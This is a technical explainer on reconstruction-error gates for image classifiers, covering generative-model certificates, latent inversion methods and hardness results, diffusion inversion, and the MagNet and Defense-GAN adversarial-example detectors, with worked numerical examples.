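# Reconstruction-error gates for neural network certificates over generated inputs

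## What a certificate over generated inputs covers

A reconstruction-error gate screens inputs to a neural network classifier. For each input, the gate looks for the most similar input that a generative model can produce, measures the distance between the two, and rejects the input if the distance exceeds a threshold. The best-known gates were meant to keep manipulated images away from a classifier. Researchers can now prove that a classifier gives the same answer on every input that a generative model produces from some region. A gate might also connect such a proof to the inputs that a camera or scanner delivers, depending on what the proof covers.

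A classifier takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of n pixel values, and computes one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score, and its margin is that score minus the next highest. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier's answer changes, although a person would see no reason for it to. The size of the change depends on the norm used to measure it. The infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. Adding 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of a small image is a change of 0.1 in the infinity norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, so a threshold on the size of a change has to specify the norm.

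A white-box attacker knows every parameter of the system, a grey-box attacker knows the design but not the parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither and can only submit inputs and see the results.

The standard robustness certificate is a proof that a network assigns the class of a given image y to every input in the ball of radius ε around y. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, objected that such a proof is local because it concerns one image at a time from a finite test set. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, objected that no simple formula describes a street sign under varying amounts of snow, and that a ball around a clean photograph of the sign is a poor substitute.

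Generators can avoid both problems. A generator G is a neural network that turns a short list of k numbers, the latent code z, into a full input. It may come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), where it is trained against a second network, the discriminator, that tries to tell generated images from real ones. It may also be the decoder half of an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a latent code and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The range of the generator is the set of all its outputs G(z). Nearby codes usually produce similar images, so a small region of latent space can represent all the views of one head, or one sign under every amount of snow.

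### Joining the generator to the classifier

Fijalkow and Gupta connect the output of G to the input of the classifier f, forming one network that takes a latent code and returns class scores. This joined network is informative even without proofs. They tested eight classifiers of handwritten digits, all above 99% accuracy on the usual test set. On digits from a GAN whose training images included rotated, sheared and shifted copies, accuracy ranged from 92.82% to 97.66%. They also searched latent space for pairs of nearby codes whose images receive different classes, once by only running the networks and once using their gradients. Both searches succeeded in under a minute.

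Sampling and searching can find failures but cannot rule them out. A verifier can, because it works with sets instead of single points. It starts from a region Z of latent codes and computes, layer by layer, a set that is certain to contain every value the layer can output. If the last set lies entirely where class A has the highest score, the classifier assigns A to every G(z) with z in Z. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the computed sets are larger than the true ones and the points outside the region where A scores highest may not correspond to any latent code. Wu and colleagues check each apparent counterexample against the real network and, if it is spurious, tighten the approximation around it. They had particular difficulty with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many image generators apply in the last layer. Earlier verifiers could only enclose it loosely between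 straight lines.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) give a clear example of such a certificate in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*. They wanted to prove that a network that detects facial attributes ("bald", "young") gives the same answer as a head turns. Their method, ApproxLine, encodes a photograph and its mirror image and draws the straight segment between the two latent codes. Decoding points along that segment yields faces at intermediate angles. The certificate has to hold for all the infinitely many points on the segment.

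The networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers by zero. A straight segment in latent space bends at each point where a unit switches on or off, so after many layers it becomes a long chain of straight pieces. Enclosing the whole chain in a single convex shape is too imprecise, because any such shape also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images. That average shows two faint, overlaid faces, on which an attribute detector cannot be expected to be reliable. Keeping every piece exactly is possible but can exhaust memory. ApproxLine keeps some pieces as exact segments and merges short neighbouring ones into boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each number.

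The method also tracks probabilities. In the paper's small worked example, the decoder output is a chain of four segments with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, where each weight is the probability that a uniformly random point on the latent segment maps to that output segment. A ReLU layer splits two of them, leaving six, and ApproxLine merges five of the six into one box with weight 0.6. At the output, class 1 wins everywhere in the box, so the detector chooses class 1 with probability at least 0.6. A deterministic certificate would have failed because class 2 wins at a point in the remaining segment.

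On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes, Mirman and colleagues ran a decoder of 74,128 neurons and a detector of 24,676. For the turning head, they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay constant along the entire segment. When they added a "mustache" direction to a face's latent code, they proved 30 constant. For "no beard", which was not among them, they bounded the share of the segment with the right answer between 0.83522 and 0.83528. Sampling can estimate the same share, but with a small chance of error that these bounds avoid, provided the arithmetic is right. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), a later version of this work, calls the verifier GenProve. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also certifies along latent segments, but first adjusts the generator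 so that moving a code in one direction continuously changes one visible property without changing the others.

Verification tools have improved considerably since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports several benchmarks in which a generator feeds a second network. One joins a generator that shears images to a digit classifier, and six tools solved all 72 of its problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Another tests whether a generated road image shows a vehicle at the requested distance, with one distance value and a four-number noise vector as inputs. The two best tools solved 95.2% of its problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. A third joins an image generator to a controller for a taxiing aircraft, and nine tools solved all 60 of its problems. These networks are small by the standards of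 current image generators, but for problems of this size, the proof itself is no longer the main obstacle.

### What exactly the proof establishes

Written out, the conclusion of a deterministic latent-space certificate is:

For every latent code z in the region Z, the classifier f assigns class A to G(z).

The certificate covers only the region Z. For Mirman and colleagues, Z is a single segment in a latent space of 32 or 64 dimensions, so the images it covers form one thin curve. The proof does not cover any other codes, even those right next to the segment. The probabilistic version is also limited to the segment. Its 0.835 is a fraction of the segment's length, not the chance that the detector gets a real bearded person right.

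The certificate does not cover the original photographs either, which matters more for gates. The ends of the segment are the encodings of the two photographs, and the decoder turns these into reconstructions that resemble the originals but do not equal them. Mirman and colleagues print originals and reconstructions side by side, and the difference is visible. The attribute detector could classify a photograph and its reconstruction differently without contradicting anything they proved.

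A generator can also produce unrealistic inputs. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, 96 were correctly identified and 4 were "rubbish" or misread. A proof over such a generator has to cover the unrealistic images too, which can make a certificate harder to obtain, and a counterexample may be an image that nobody cares about. But these images do not weaken a certificate once it is obtained, so they are a less serious problem than the real inputs that the generator misses.

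Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can be only as good as the generator. They cite a theorem about conditional variational autoencoders, which are generators that take an image as well as a latent code. Under this theorem, if training has gone well enough, then with high probability a real altered image lies within some small distance β of an image that the generator produces from a code of limited size. However, the certificate covers only images that the generator produces, so it may not cover a real image that is close to one of them.

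A smaller reservation is that many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, whereas the deployed network computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that points extremely close to a decision boundary can change sides depending on the details of the software. From here on, a certificate means a correct proof about the network as a mathematical function.

### Why a gate cannot demand an exact match

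The simplest safe way to use the certificate would be a gate that accepts an input x only if x equals G(z) for some z in the certified region. Every accepted input would then be covered, but for geometric reasons the gate would accept almost nothing.

If a generator G is built from ReLUs or other piecewise-linear units and maps k latent dimensions to n > k input dimensions, its range has zero volume in the input space. For all latent codes that produce the same on/off pattern of ReLUs, G(z) = Mz + b for a fixed n-by-k matrix M and vector b. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (2020) describes in detail how the generator maps each convex region of latent space to a flat piece of input space. Each piece has at most k dimensions, so its n-dimensional volume is zero, just as a line segment has zero area. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N on/off patterns, so the range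 is a finite union of these pieces and has zero volume, as does the part of it that comes from the certified region.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove the same for networks with smooth increasing units such as the sigmoid. They point out that a low-dimensional input does not by itself guarantee a thin output, since a continuous curve can fill an entire square, so the proof has to rely on neural networks being made of well-behaved layers. The face decoders above take at most 64 latent numbers as input, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values.

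Zero volume alone does not guarantee that real inputs fall outside the set of generated inputs. If real inputs had a probability density over all n dimensions, as they would if a camera added a little independent noise to each pixel, the chance that one exactly matched a generated input would be zero. But real images may also occupy only a thin surface, and the two surfaces may coincide. Arjovsky and Bottou show that if each of two thin surfaces is shifted by an independent random amount, however tiny, then with probability 1 they meet, if at all, only in a set with zero volume within each. This result describes typical pairs of surfaces and does not rule out a coincidence for one particular generator and dataset. Their experiment suggests that no such coincidence occurs in practice. They froze a generator after 1, 10 or 25 passes through the training data and trained a new discriminator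 to tell its images from real ones. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even where the generated samples looked very good.

Stored images have only finitely many possible values, so "volume" is strictly an idealisation. One could round G(z) to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file and require the result to equal the stored image. On a scale from 0 to 1, this allows each pixel to differ by up to 1/510. That is a tolerance in the infinity norm, but it is far too small to admit most photographs.

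A useful gate therefore needs an explicit tolerance τ, and accepts x if some generated input lies within distance τ of x. The accepted set then includes a full n-dimensional ball around each generated input, so it has positive volume. The generator's range still has zero volume, so the certificate covers almost none of the volume that the gate accepts.

### An example in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example shows how this goes wrong. The latent code is a single number z between 1 and 3, and the generator is G(z) = (z, 0), so its range is the line segment from (1, 0) to (3, 0). The classifier f assigns class A to an input (x1, x2) when x1 − 4·x2 > 0, and class B otherwise.

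At a generated input, the expression x1 − 4·x2 equals z − 0 = z, which is at least 1 and therefore positive. So f assigns class A to every G(z), which certifies the entire interval from 1 to 3.

A gate in front of f with a tolerance of 0.5 in the Euclidean norm accepts the input (1.2, 0.4), because the closest generated input, (1.2, 0), is 0.4 away. But 1.2 − 4·0.4 = −0.4, so f assigns class B. Acceptance by the gate therefore doesn't guarantee that the certificate applies or that f assigns class A.

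The proof is correct, and the gate found the true closest point and measured the distance without error. The certificate applied to (1.2, 0), where f does return A, but the input was a different point. The function f changes quickly in the vertical direction. At (1.2, 0), x1 − 4·x2 is 1.2, and moving up by 0.4 lowers it by 1.6, which makes it negative. The certificate covers only points on the axis, so it doesn't limit how f behaves above or below the axis.

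Many accepted inputs besides (1.2, 0.4) contradict the certified answer. The accepted region is a strip of length 2 and height 1 with a half-disc at each end, and its area is about 2.79. Class B covers about 0.23 of that area, or 8%. If accepted inputs were spread evenly over the region, about one in twelve would contradict the certified answer. An attacker who knows f could choose an input from that 8% every time.

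A smaller tolerance would fix this gate, since f changes at a known rate and the certified points all lie some distance from class B. But 0.5 did not look unreasonable beforehand, and neither the certificate nor the reconstruction error showed that it was too large. For an image classifier with thousands of input dimensions, the input space cannot be plotted, and even finding the closest generated input becomes a hard search. What must a gate check before the certificate's claim can be applied to a real input that it accepts?

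## Finding the generated input closest to a real one

To find the generated input closest to a real input x, a gate searches for a latent code z whose output G(z) is as close to x as possible. Researchers call this search inversion. The output it ends on is the reconstruction of x, and its distance from x is the reconstruction error. An exact search would end on the projection of x onto the generator's range, which is (1.2, 0) for the point (1.2, 0.4) in the example above. That example can be solved from a drawing, but a trained generator has no formula for its closest output, so practical methods search step by step and stop at a code that seems good enough.

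### Gradient descent from many starting points

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, use a simple version of this search. They train a GAN on unattacked images and then give the classifier a reconstruction of each incoming image instead of the image itself. The search minimises the squared Euclidean distance ||G(z) − x||². It changes only z, while the weights of G stay fixed:

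1. Draw a random latent code z.
2. Compute G(z), its squared distance to x, and the gradient of that distance with respect to z, which is the direction in latent space in which the distance grows fastest.
3. Move z a small step in the opposite direction, and repeat until z has taken L steps.
4. Do all of this from R random starting codes and keep the final code with the smallest distance.

Restarts matter because the distance, as a function of z, has many local minima. Gradient descent from a bad starting point can end on a clear picture of a different digit, where no small change to z reduces the distance.

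To measure the effect of L and R, Samangouei and colleagues attacked images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with the fast gradient sign method. This attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount, here 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increases a classifier's error. The attack was black-box, with the directions computed on a substitute network. They then tested the classifier, which they had trained on reconstructions, on the reconstructed digits.

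| Starts R | Steps L | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 100 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

With one start, the classifier gets 30% of the unattacked digits wrong. Additional starts help a great deal, and they help more than longer runs for the same amount of computation. Twenty starts of 100 steps and ten starts of 200 steps both take 2,000 gradient steps, but accuracy under attack is 94.6% with twenty starts and 92.1% with ten. The starts can also run in parallel. At 50 steps on one graphics card, a single start took 0.137 seconds per image and 20 starts took 0.209 seconds.

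More steps keep improving accuracy on unattacked digits, but under attack, accuracy peaks at around 400 steps and then falls. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the fall to the search retaining some of the adversarial noise. Some generated images can imitate part of the attacker's change, and a long search finds them. The effect is less clear on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where accuracy under attack was 55.2% at 800 steps and 53.4% at 1,600, with reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 2.3 points.

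Stopping the search early helps Defense-GAN because a rough reconstruction leaves out more of the attacker's change. When the reconstruction error is used to measure how far x is from the generator's range, as in Samangouei and colleagues' detection test, stopping early only makes the measurement less accurate.

### Encoders

The MagNet defence (Meng and Chen, 2017) avoids the search by using autoencoders, whose encoder produces the code in one forward pass. Defense-GAN with L = 200 and R = 10 needs 2,000 forward and backward passes through its generator per image. The encoder is faster but less accurate than the search, because it has learned to do well on average over its training images and gets only one attempt at each new one. *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) describes the same trade-off for face generators.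 It uses an encoder for incoming photographs, which have to be processed in real time, and optimisation for reference images, whose codes can be stored and reused.

The two combine easily if the encoder supplies the starting code and gradient descent refines it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion*, did this with the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. They list the plain encoder–decoder reconstruction as the upper bound on quality for any inversion method, but their refined codes beat it on all three models they tested, so the encoder's code was not the best input for the decoder.

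### One layer at a time

Another approach inverts the generator one layer at a time, starting from the output. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, begin with a single ReLU layer, whose i-th output is x_i = max(0, w_i·z + b_i). If x_i is positive, then w_i·z + b_i = x_i. If x_i is zero, then w_i·z + b_i ≤ 0. These constraints are linear, so a linear program can find a z that satisfies them. If x contains noise, the algorithm allows each equation an error of up to ε in either direction and increases ε until a solution exists.

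With several layers, many values may satisfy the last layer's constraints, but the layer before may be able to produce only some of them. There is no obvious way to choose.

Lei and colleagues compared their linear programs with gradient descent on a small GAN for handwritten digits, with 20 latent numbers, 60 hidden units and 784 pixels. The targets were generated digits with added noise, so a good latent code existed for each one. The linear programs recovered it accurately most of the time. Gradient descent, with up to 10,000 steps, usually got stuck in a local minimum.

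The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) describes a variant for large GANs that trains a small network to invert each layer and aims to invert only the generator's final layers. This is easier than inverting the whole generator, but it recovers only the input to those final layers, and there may be no latent code z that produces that input. If there is none, a certificate over a region of latent codes would not cover the reconstruction.

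### Hardness results and recovery guarantees

No algorithm can be both fast and exact for every generator unless some widely held conjectures about computation are false. Lei and colleagues prove this by encoding a logic puzzle in a network. The puzzle is to make every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "a or not-b or c". Each latent number stands for one variable, with 1 for true and −1 for false. A unit that computes max(0, −a + b − c − 2) outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 otherwise, and the last layer adds up the outputs of the units for all the clauses. A code z with G(z) = 0 therefore solves the puzzle. Deciding whether such a code exists is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Extra layers force real-valued latent numbers to be 1 or −1, so the result also holds for real-valued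 codes, in networks with only four layers.

A gate only has to decide whether some G(z) lies within a given distance of x, not find the closest one. In *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, Keles and Hegde (2023) show that even this decision takes time that grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions in the worst case. Their result is for the Euclidean norm and assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

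These are worst cases, and the networks in the proofs exist only to encode puzzles. Other results show that inversion is easy under certain assumptions:

- For Lei and colleagues, x must be an exact output of G, the weights must be random draws from a Gaussian distribution, and each layer must have at least 2.1 times as many units as the one before. About half the units in a layer are then positive, which gives enough equations to determine the layer's input uniquely with high probability. With noise, they can still bound the error in the recovered code, but the bound is multiplied by a constant factor for each layer.
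- Cocola (2022), in *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors*, proves that gradient descent succeeds even if some layers are narrower than the one before, as in many real image generators. The weights must still be random, the target must lie in the range apart from small noise, and every layer must be wide enough relative to the latent dimension. The algorithm also needs a small trick: before each step it compares the current code with its negative and keeps the better one, because the error has a misleading flat point on the opposite side of latent space.
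- Yi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Detection Using Generative Models with Theoretical Performance Guarantees*, consider a target in which a few values are badly wrong. They minimise the sum of absolute differences instead of squared ones, so that a few large errors do not drag the reconstruction towards them. If at most l values are corrupted, the code that disagrees with the target in the fewest places is always the right one exactly when the outputs of any other code differ from the true ones in at least 2l + 1 places.

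*When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) does not assume random weights and gives conditions under which only one code fits, regardless of the search algorithm. Most of this theory still doesn't cover real images, because they do not lie in the generator's range and may be far from it. Trained weights are also far from random. The guarantees may help explain why gradient descent often works, but they can't certify the result of a particular search on a particular photograph.

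Inversion also becomes hard when the certified region has many dimensions. It is easy for the turning head, whose certified outputs form a chain of straight pieces. A simple formula gives the point closest to x on each piece, and the closest of these points is the exact projection.

### Two sources of error, and why a bad search is safe

The reconstruction error has two parts. Write d for the true distance from x to the closest generated input, and e for the distance to the one that the search found. Then

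e = d + s, with s ≥ 0.

The distance d is the representation error, which exists because G cannot produce x. Only a better generator can reduce it. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that the average of d over real inputs tends to zero if the GAN has enough capacity and its training converges, but actual GANs meet neither condition fully. The remainder s is the search error, which more steps, more restarts or a better encoder can reduce.

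Only e can be observed for a real photograph. The search error s can be measured separately on generated inputs, where d is zero and the whole error comes from the search, but the search may do worse on real images. Alternatively, a verifier could try to prove that no code in the region gives an output within τ of x, but that would require a separate verification run for each input.

For any code z the search returns, G(z) is in the generator's range, so it cannot be closer to the input than the nearest point in that range. The search error therefore cannot be negative, and the reconstruction error e is an upper bound on the true distance d. If e ≤ τ, then d ≤ τ, however poor the search was. If e > τ, the gate rejects the input, possibly wrongly, since d may still be at most τ.

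In the two-dimensional example, where the tolerance is 0.5, the input (1.2, 0.4) is 0.4 from the range, so the gate should accept it. If the search stops early at z = 1.5, which generates the point (1.5, 0), the measured distance is 0.5 and the gate still accepts the input. If the search stops at z = 1.6, the measured distance is 0.57 and the gate wrongly rejects the input. The input (2, 0.7) is at least 0.7 from every generated point, so the gate rejects it wherever the search stops.

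The gate only has to run G once on a candidate code and measure the distance, which makes it much easier to trust. The search for that code can use any method, including one with no guarantee, and even the sender of the image could supply the code. The search can also use a different norm, as long as the gate measures the distance in the norm of the tolerance. A weak search causes false rejections of ordinary inputs. If the classifier sees the reconstruction instead of x, a weak search can also make an attack possible, but it cannot make a distant input look close.

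The argument requires that G(z) come from the same generator as in the certificate and that z lie in the certified region. Some popular ways of lowering the error break one of these conditions. Pivotal tuning, one of the inversion methods in *Condition Matters in Full-head 3D GANs* (2026), adjusts the generator's weights to fit each image, so the remaining error is not a distance to the range of the original generator. StyleGAN, a widely used face generator, can take a separate code at each layer instead of one shared code. This lets it generate more images, but a certificate over shared codes does not cover the additional ones.

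### What changes with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, using a network that estimates the noise in a noisy image. It has no decoder that turns a short code into an image in one pass. The easiest way to reconstruct a real image x with such a model is to add noise to x and have the model remove that noise. If the added noise is small, the result keeps most of x, including much of what an attacker may have added, but if it is large, the result may be a different picture.

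The original sampling method, DDPM, adds fresh random noise at every step, so the same starting noise z can lead to many images. A certificate about G(z) for every z in a region needs a function G that gives one image for each z, and DDPM does not provide one. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) studies the deterministic variant, DDIM, which leaves out the random term, so the starting noise determines the image and can serve as a latent code.

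The models that Zeng and colleagues test work directly on pixels, so this code, the noise map, has as many values as the image. The argument that the range has zero volume therefore does not apply. Zeng and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that no two noise maps give the same image. If they are right, the range has positive volume, and attacked images may well lie inside it. A small reconstruction error would then be weak evidence that x is an ordinary image, and the gate would have to rely mainly on whether the code lies in the certified region.

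Inverting DDIM means running its steps backwards. Each backward step computes a noisier image, but doing so exactly requires the network's noise estimate for that same image. Plain DDIM inversion uses the estimate for the current image instead. Zeng and colleagues found that this substitution causes large errors in the steps closest to the clean image, even when the process has 1,000 steps. Fixed-point methods improve on plain inversion by feeding each result back into the formula until the result stops changing. On generated faces, bedrooms and churches, existing methods reconstructed the image reasonably well but consistently failed to recover the noise map that had produced it. Zeng and colleagues improved both the reconstruction and the recovery of the noise map by using gradient descent for the first backward step and fixed-point iteration for the rest.

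A gate can use any code in the certified region whose output is close enough to the real input, even if it is not the original code. But if the region contains only typical noise maps, a code that does not resemble ordinary noise will fall outside it.

Many large image generators run the diffusion process inside the compressed space of an autoencoder. They can only produce images that the decoder can output, so d is again positive for most real images. A certificate would also have to cover every diffusion step. Chen and colleagues use 50, so a verifier would have to handle 50 passes through a large network, then the decoder and the classifier, far more than in the verification benchmarks described earlier.

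### Errors on real images in 2025 and 2026

Papers on inversion usually report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher is better. For pixel values between 0 and 1, 20 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.1 per value and 40 dB to 0.01. Multiplying the root-mean-square error by the square root of the number of values gives the Euclidean distance that a gate would compare with τ.

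Chen and colleagues used three versions of Stable Diffusion to invert all 5,000 everyday photographs in the COCO 2017 validation set. The last column of the table converts their best average PSNR into a Euclidean distance. This slightly understates the average distance because the PSNR was averaged in decibels.

| Model and image size | Plain DDIM inversion | Encoder and decoder only | Best inversion | Best inversion, Euclidean distance |
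|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, 512 × 512 | 14.10 dB | 26.75 dB | 28.14 dB | about 35 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1, 768 × 768 | 14.80 dB | 30.09 dB | 30.72 dB | about 39 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 1024 × 1024 | 16.04 dB | 32.28 dB | 32.52 dB | about 42 |

For v1.5, the best result corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.039, or 10 of the 256 brightness levels. The infinity-norm error is at least as large.

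Nearly all of the error in plain DDIM inversion is search error. With a better search that still used the encoder's own code, Chen and colleagues reached 26.65 dB on v1.5, almost the same as the encoder and decoder alone. Refining the code then lowered the typical Euclidean distance from about 41 to 35. Refining for absolute pixel differences alone lowered it to about 31 but made the images too smooth. All three distances are upper bounds on the distance to the decoder's range. Most inversion research aims for images that look right or are easy to edit, so a gate designer who refines directly in the norm that defines the tolerance can probably do better than the published figures.

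Some of the other methods in this comparison get good figures by storing extra information. TIC, for example, reuses internal features from the inversion run, which Chen and colleagues count as 759 million additional parameters on v1.5. Its reconstructions depend on these features as well as the noise map, so their errors do not bound an image's distance to the range of a fixed generator that takes only a noise map. Even the methods that store nothing extra give the generator a caption of each image as a text prompt, so a certificate would have to fix that prompt or cover every prompt the gate may use.

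Reconstruction figures from different papers are hard to compare. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) reports 29.7 dB for plain DDIM inversion on COCO 2017 with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 50 steps. Chen and colleagues measured 14.1 dB with v1.5 and the same number of steps, which is six times the root-mean-square error. The tolerance for a gate therefore has to come from measurements on the exact system that will run.

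Inversion also becomes more accurate with more computation in newer generators based on rectified flow, a relative of diffusion that moves from noise to image along nearly straight paths. For the rectified-flow model FLUX, *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) reports 33.7 dB with 16 steps and 38.2 dB with 32. *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) reports that correcting the path during inversion gains 1.22 dB with one standard solver and 1.55 dB with another, reducing root-mean-square error by 13% and 16%.

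## Rejecting inputs by their reconstruction error

A gate's designer has to choose the tolerance τ. For the best-known gates, designers measured the reconstruction errors of ordinary images and set τ just high enough for nearly all of them to pass. One could instead derive τ from the classifier, by working out how far an input can lie from a certified one before its class may change.

### MagNet's error detector

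Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, assume that ordinary images lie on or near a thin surface in the input space and that most adversarial examples lie off it. They train an autoencoder, written ae, on unattacked images only, and measure the reconstruction error of a new image x as

E(x) = ||x − ae(x)||_p

The subscript p specifies the norm. With p = 1 the error is the sum of the absolute pixel differences (the L1 norm), and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance (the L2 norm). The larger p is, the more the error depends on the few pixels with the largest differences rather than on all pixels. Meng and Chen found by experiment that two detectors, one with each of these norms, were enough to cover both small and large p.

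A detector rejects x if E(x) exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Meng and Chen choose a false rejection rate acceptable for the application, compute the errors of normal images held out from training, and take a threshold that rejects no more than the chosen share of those images. They specify the highest such threshold, but raising the threshold rejects fewer images, so the rule makes sense only with the lowest.

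In the MagNet experiments, each MNIST detector could reject 0.1% of 5,000 validation images, or five images, so its threshold is the sixth-largest error. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limit was 0.5%, or 25 images. MagNet rejects an input if any of its detectors does, so the two MNIST detectors together reject at most 0.2% of the validation images.

MagNet's autoencoders have longer latent codes than the generators described so far. One of the two for MNIST reduces the image to 14 by 14 positions with three values each, which is 588 numbers for 784 pixels. The other keeps all 28 by 28 positions and has 2,352 numbers in each hidden layer. E(x) is still an upper bound on the distance from x to the autoencoder's range, but with codes this long, the range may contain many images that are not digits.

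### Converting per-pixel errors to distances

Besides the PSNR, some papers report a mean squared error per pixel. For an image with n pixel values,

Euclidean distance = √(n × mean squared error per pixel).

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the mean squared error is 0.01, the squared differences sum to 7.84 and the Euclidean distance is 2.8. Two very different errors can have this distance:

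| Measure | Every pixel wrong by 0.1 | Eight pixels wrong by 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error per pixel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum of squared differences | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| Euclidean distance (L2) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Sum of absolute differences (L1) | 78.4 | 7.9 |
| Largest difference (infinity norm) | 0.1 | 0.99 |

A gate that uses only the Euclidean distance treats both errors alike, but a gate with an L1 threshold of 50 would reject the first and accept the second.

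Defense-GAN's detection test declares an attack if ||G(z*) − x||² exceeds a threshold θ, where z* is the code that the search found. Samangouei and colleagues write this error as a sum of squares but call it the mean squared error. The test tolerates a distance of √θ if the error is a sum, but 28√θ for a 28 × 28 image if it is a mean. With θ = 0.01, these distances are 0.1 and 2.8.

### Comparing the classifier's answers

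The error detector misses attacked images whose reconstruction error is small, which come mostly from attacks that change the image very little. The attack of Carlini and Wagner, which Meng and Chen study most closely, searches for a small change that makes a wrong class win. Its confidence setting determines by how much that class must win. At low confidence, the attacked image stays close to the original, and its reconstruction error stays close to the original's.

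For these images Meng and Chen added a detector that also runs the classifier f, once on x and once on ae(x). If x is a normal image, ae(x) is nearly the same image and the two sets of class probabilities should be similar. They observed that for an attacked image the probabilities can differ a great deal even when x and ae(x) are close. To measure the difference between two sets of probabilities P and Q, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

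JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P, M) = Σ P_i log(P_i / M_i).

The divergence is zero if P and Q are equal, and it grows as they move apart.

The plain version is nearly useless because classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exaggerates gaps between scores. If a two-class classifier gives scores of 30 and 10 to an image and 20 and 10 to its reconstruction, softmax gives the leading class a probability above 0.99999999 for the image and 0.99995 for the reconstruction. The divergence is only 0.000016, although the gap between the scores has halved. Meng and Chen therefore divide all scores by a temperature T before applying softmax. With T = 10, the two probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence is 0.018, more than a thousand times larger.

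The CIFAR-10 defense used one error detector with the L1 norm and two divergence detectors with temperatures T = 10 and T = 40. The lower temperature worked better on low-confidence attacks and the higher one on high-confidence attacks. Each divergence detector could reject 1% of the validation images, and all three detectors together could reject up to 2.5%.

MagNet also replaces each accepted image with its reconstruction before classification, which corrects many low-confidence attacks. At medium confidence, the attacked images are too far from normal ones for this correction to work reliably but not far enough for the detectors to reject them all, so the two defenses together perform worse. Even then, MagNet rejected or correctly classified more than 80% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the autoencoders. Meng and Chen say they cannot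 rule out that the results were good only because the attacks were too weak.

A small divergence does not imply that x is near the generator's range, because the divergence is not a distance between inputs. A gate for certificates can still use the divergence as an additional reason to reject, since rejecting more inputs cannot invalidate a guarantee about the ones that remain.

### Defense-GAN's test against single-step attacks

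Samangouei and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They computed the reconstruction error of every test image and of a copy attacked with the fast gradient sign method, again using a substitute network in place of the real classifier. They drew receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves instead of choosing one threshold. These curves plot the share of attacked images that the test catches against the share of clean images that it wrongly rejects, for every possible θ. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

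With changes of 0.3 per pixel, the test worked well on both datasets if the search was thorough. The number of random restarts mattered most, because a poor search leaves clean images with large errors too.

As the attacker's changes to the pixels got smaller, the test became less effective, and at very small changes it could no longer catch many attacks without also rejecting many clean images. This would happen to any gate of this kind, because moving x by a Euclidean distance of r can increase its distance to the range by at most r. The point of the range that was closest before is now at most r further away. Changing each of 784 pixels by up to 0.3 moves the image by at most 8.4, and changing each by up to 0.05 moves it by at most 1.4. If the distances of clean images vary by more than 1.4, many attacked images will have errors typical of clean images. The attacker also does not have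 to move x directly away from the range, so the distance can grow by much less than r or even shrink.

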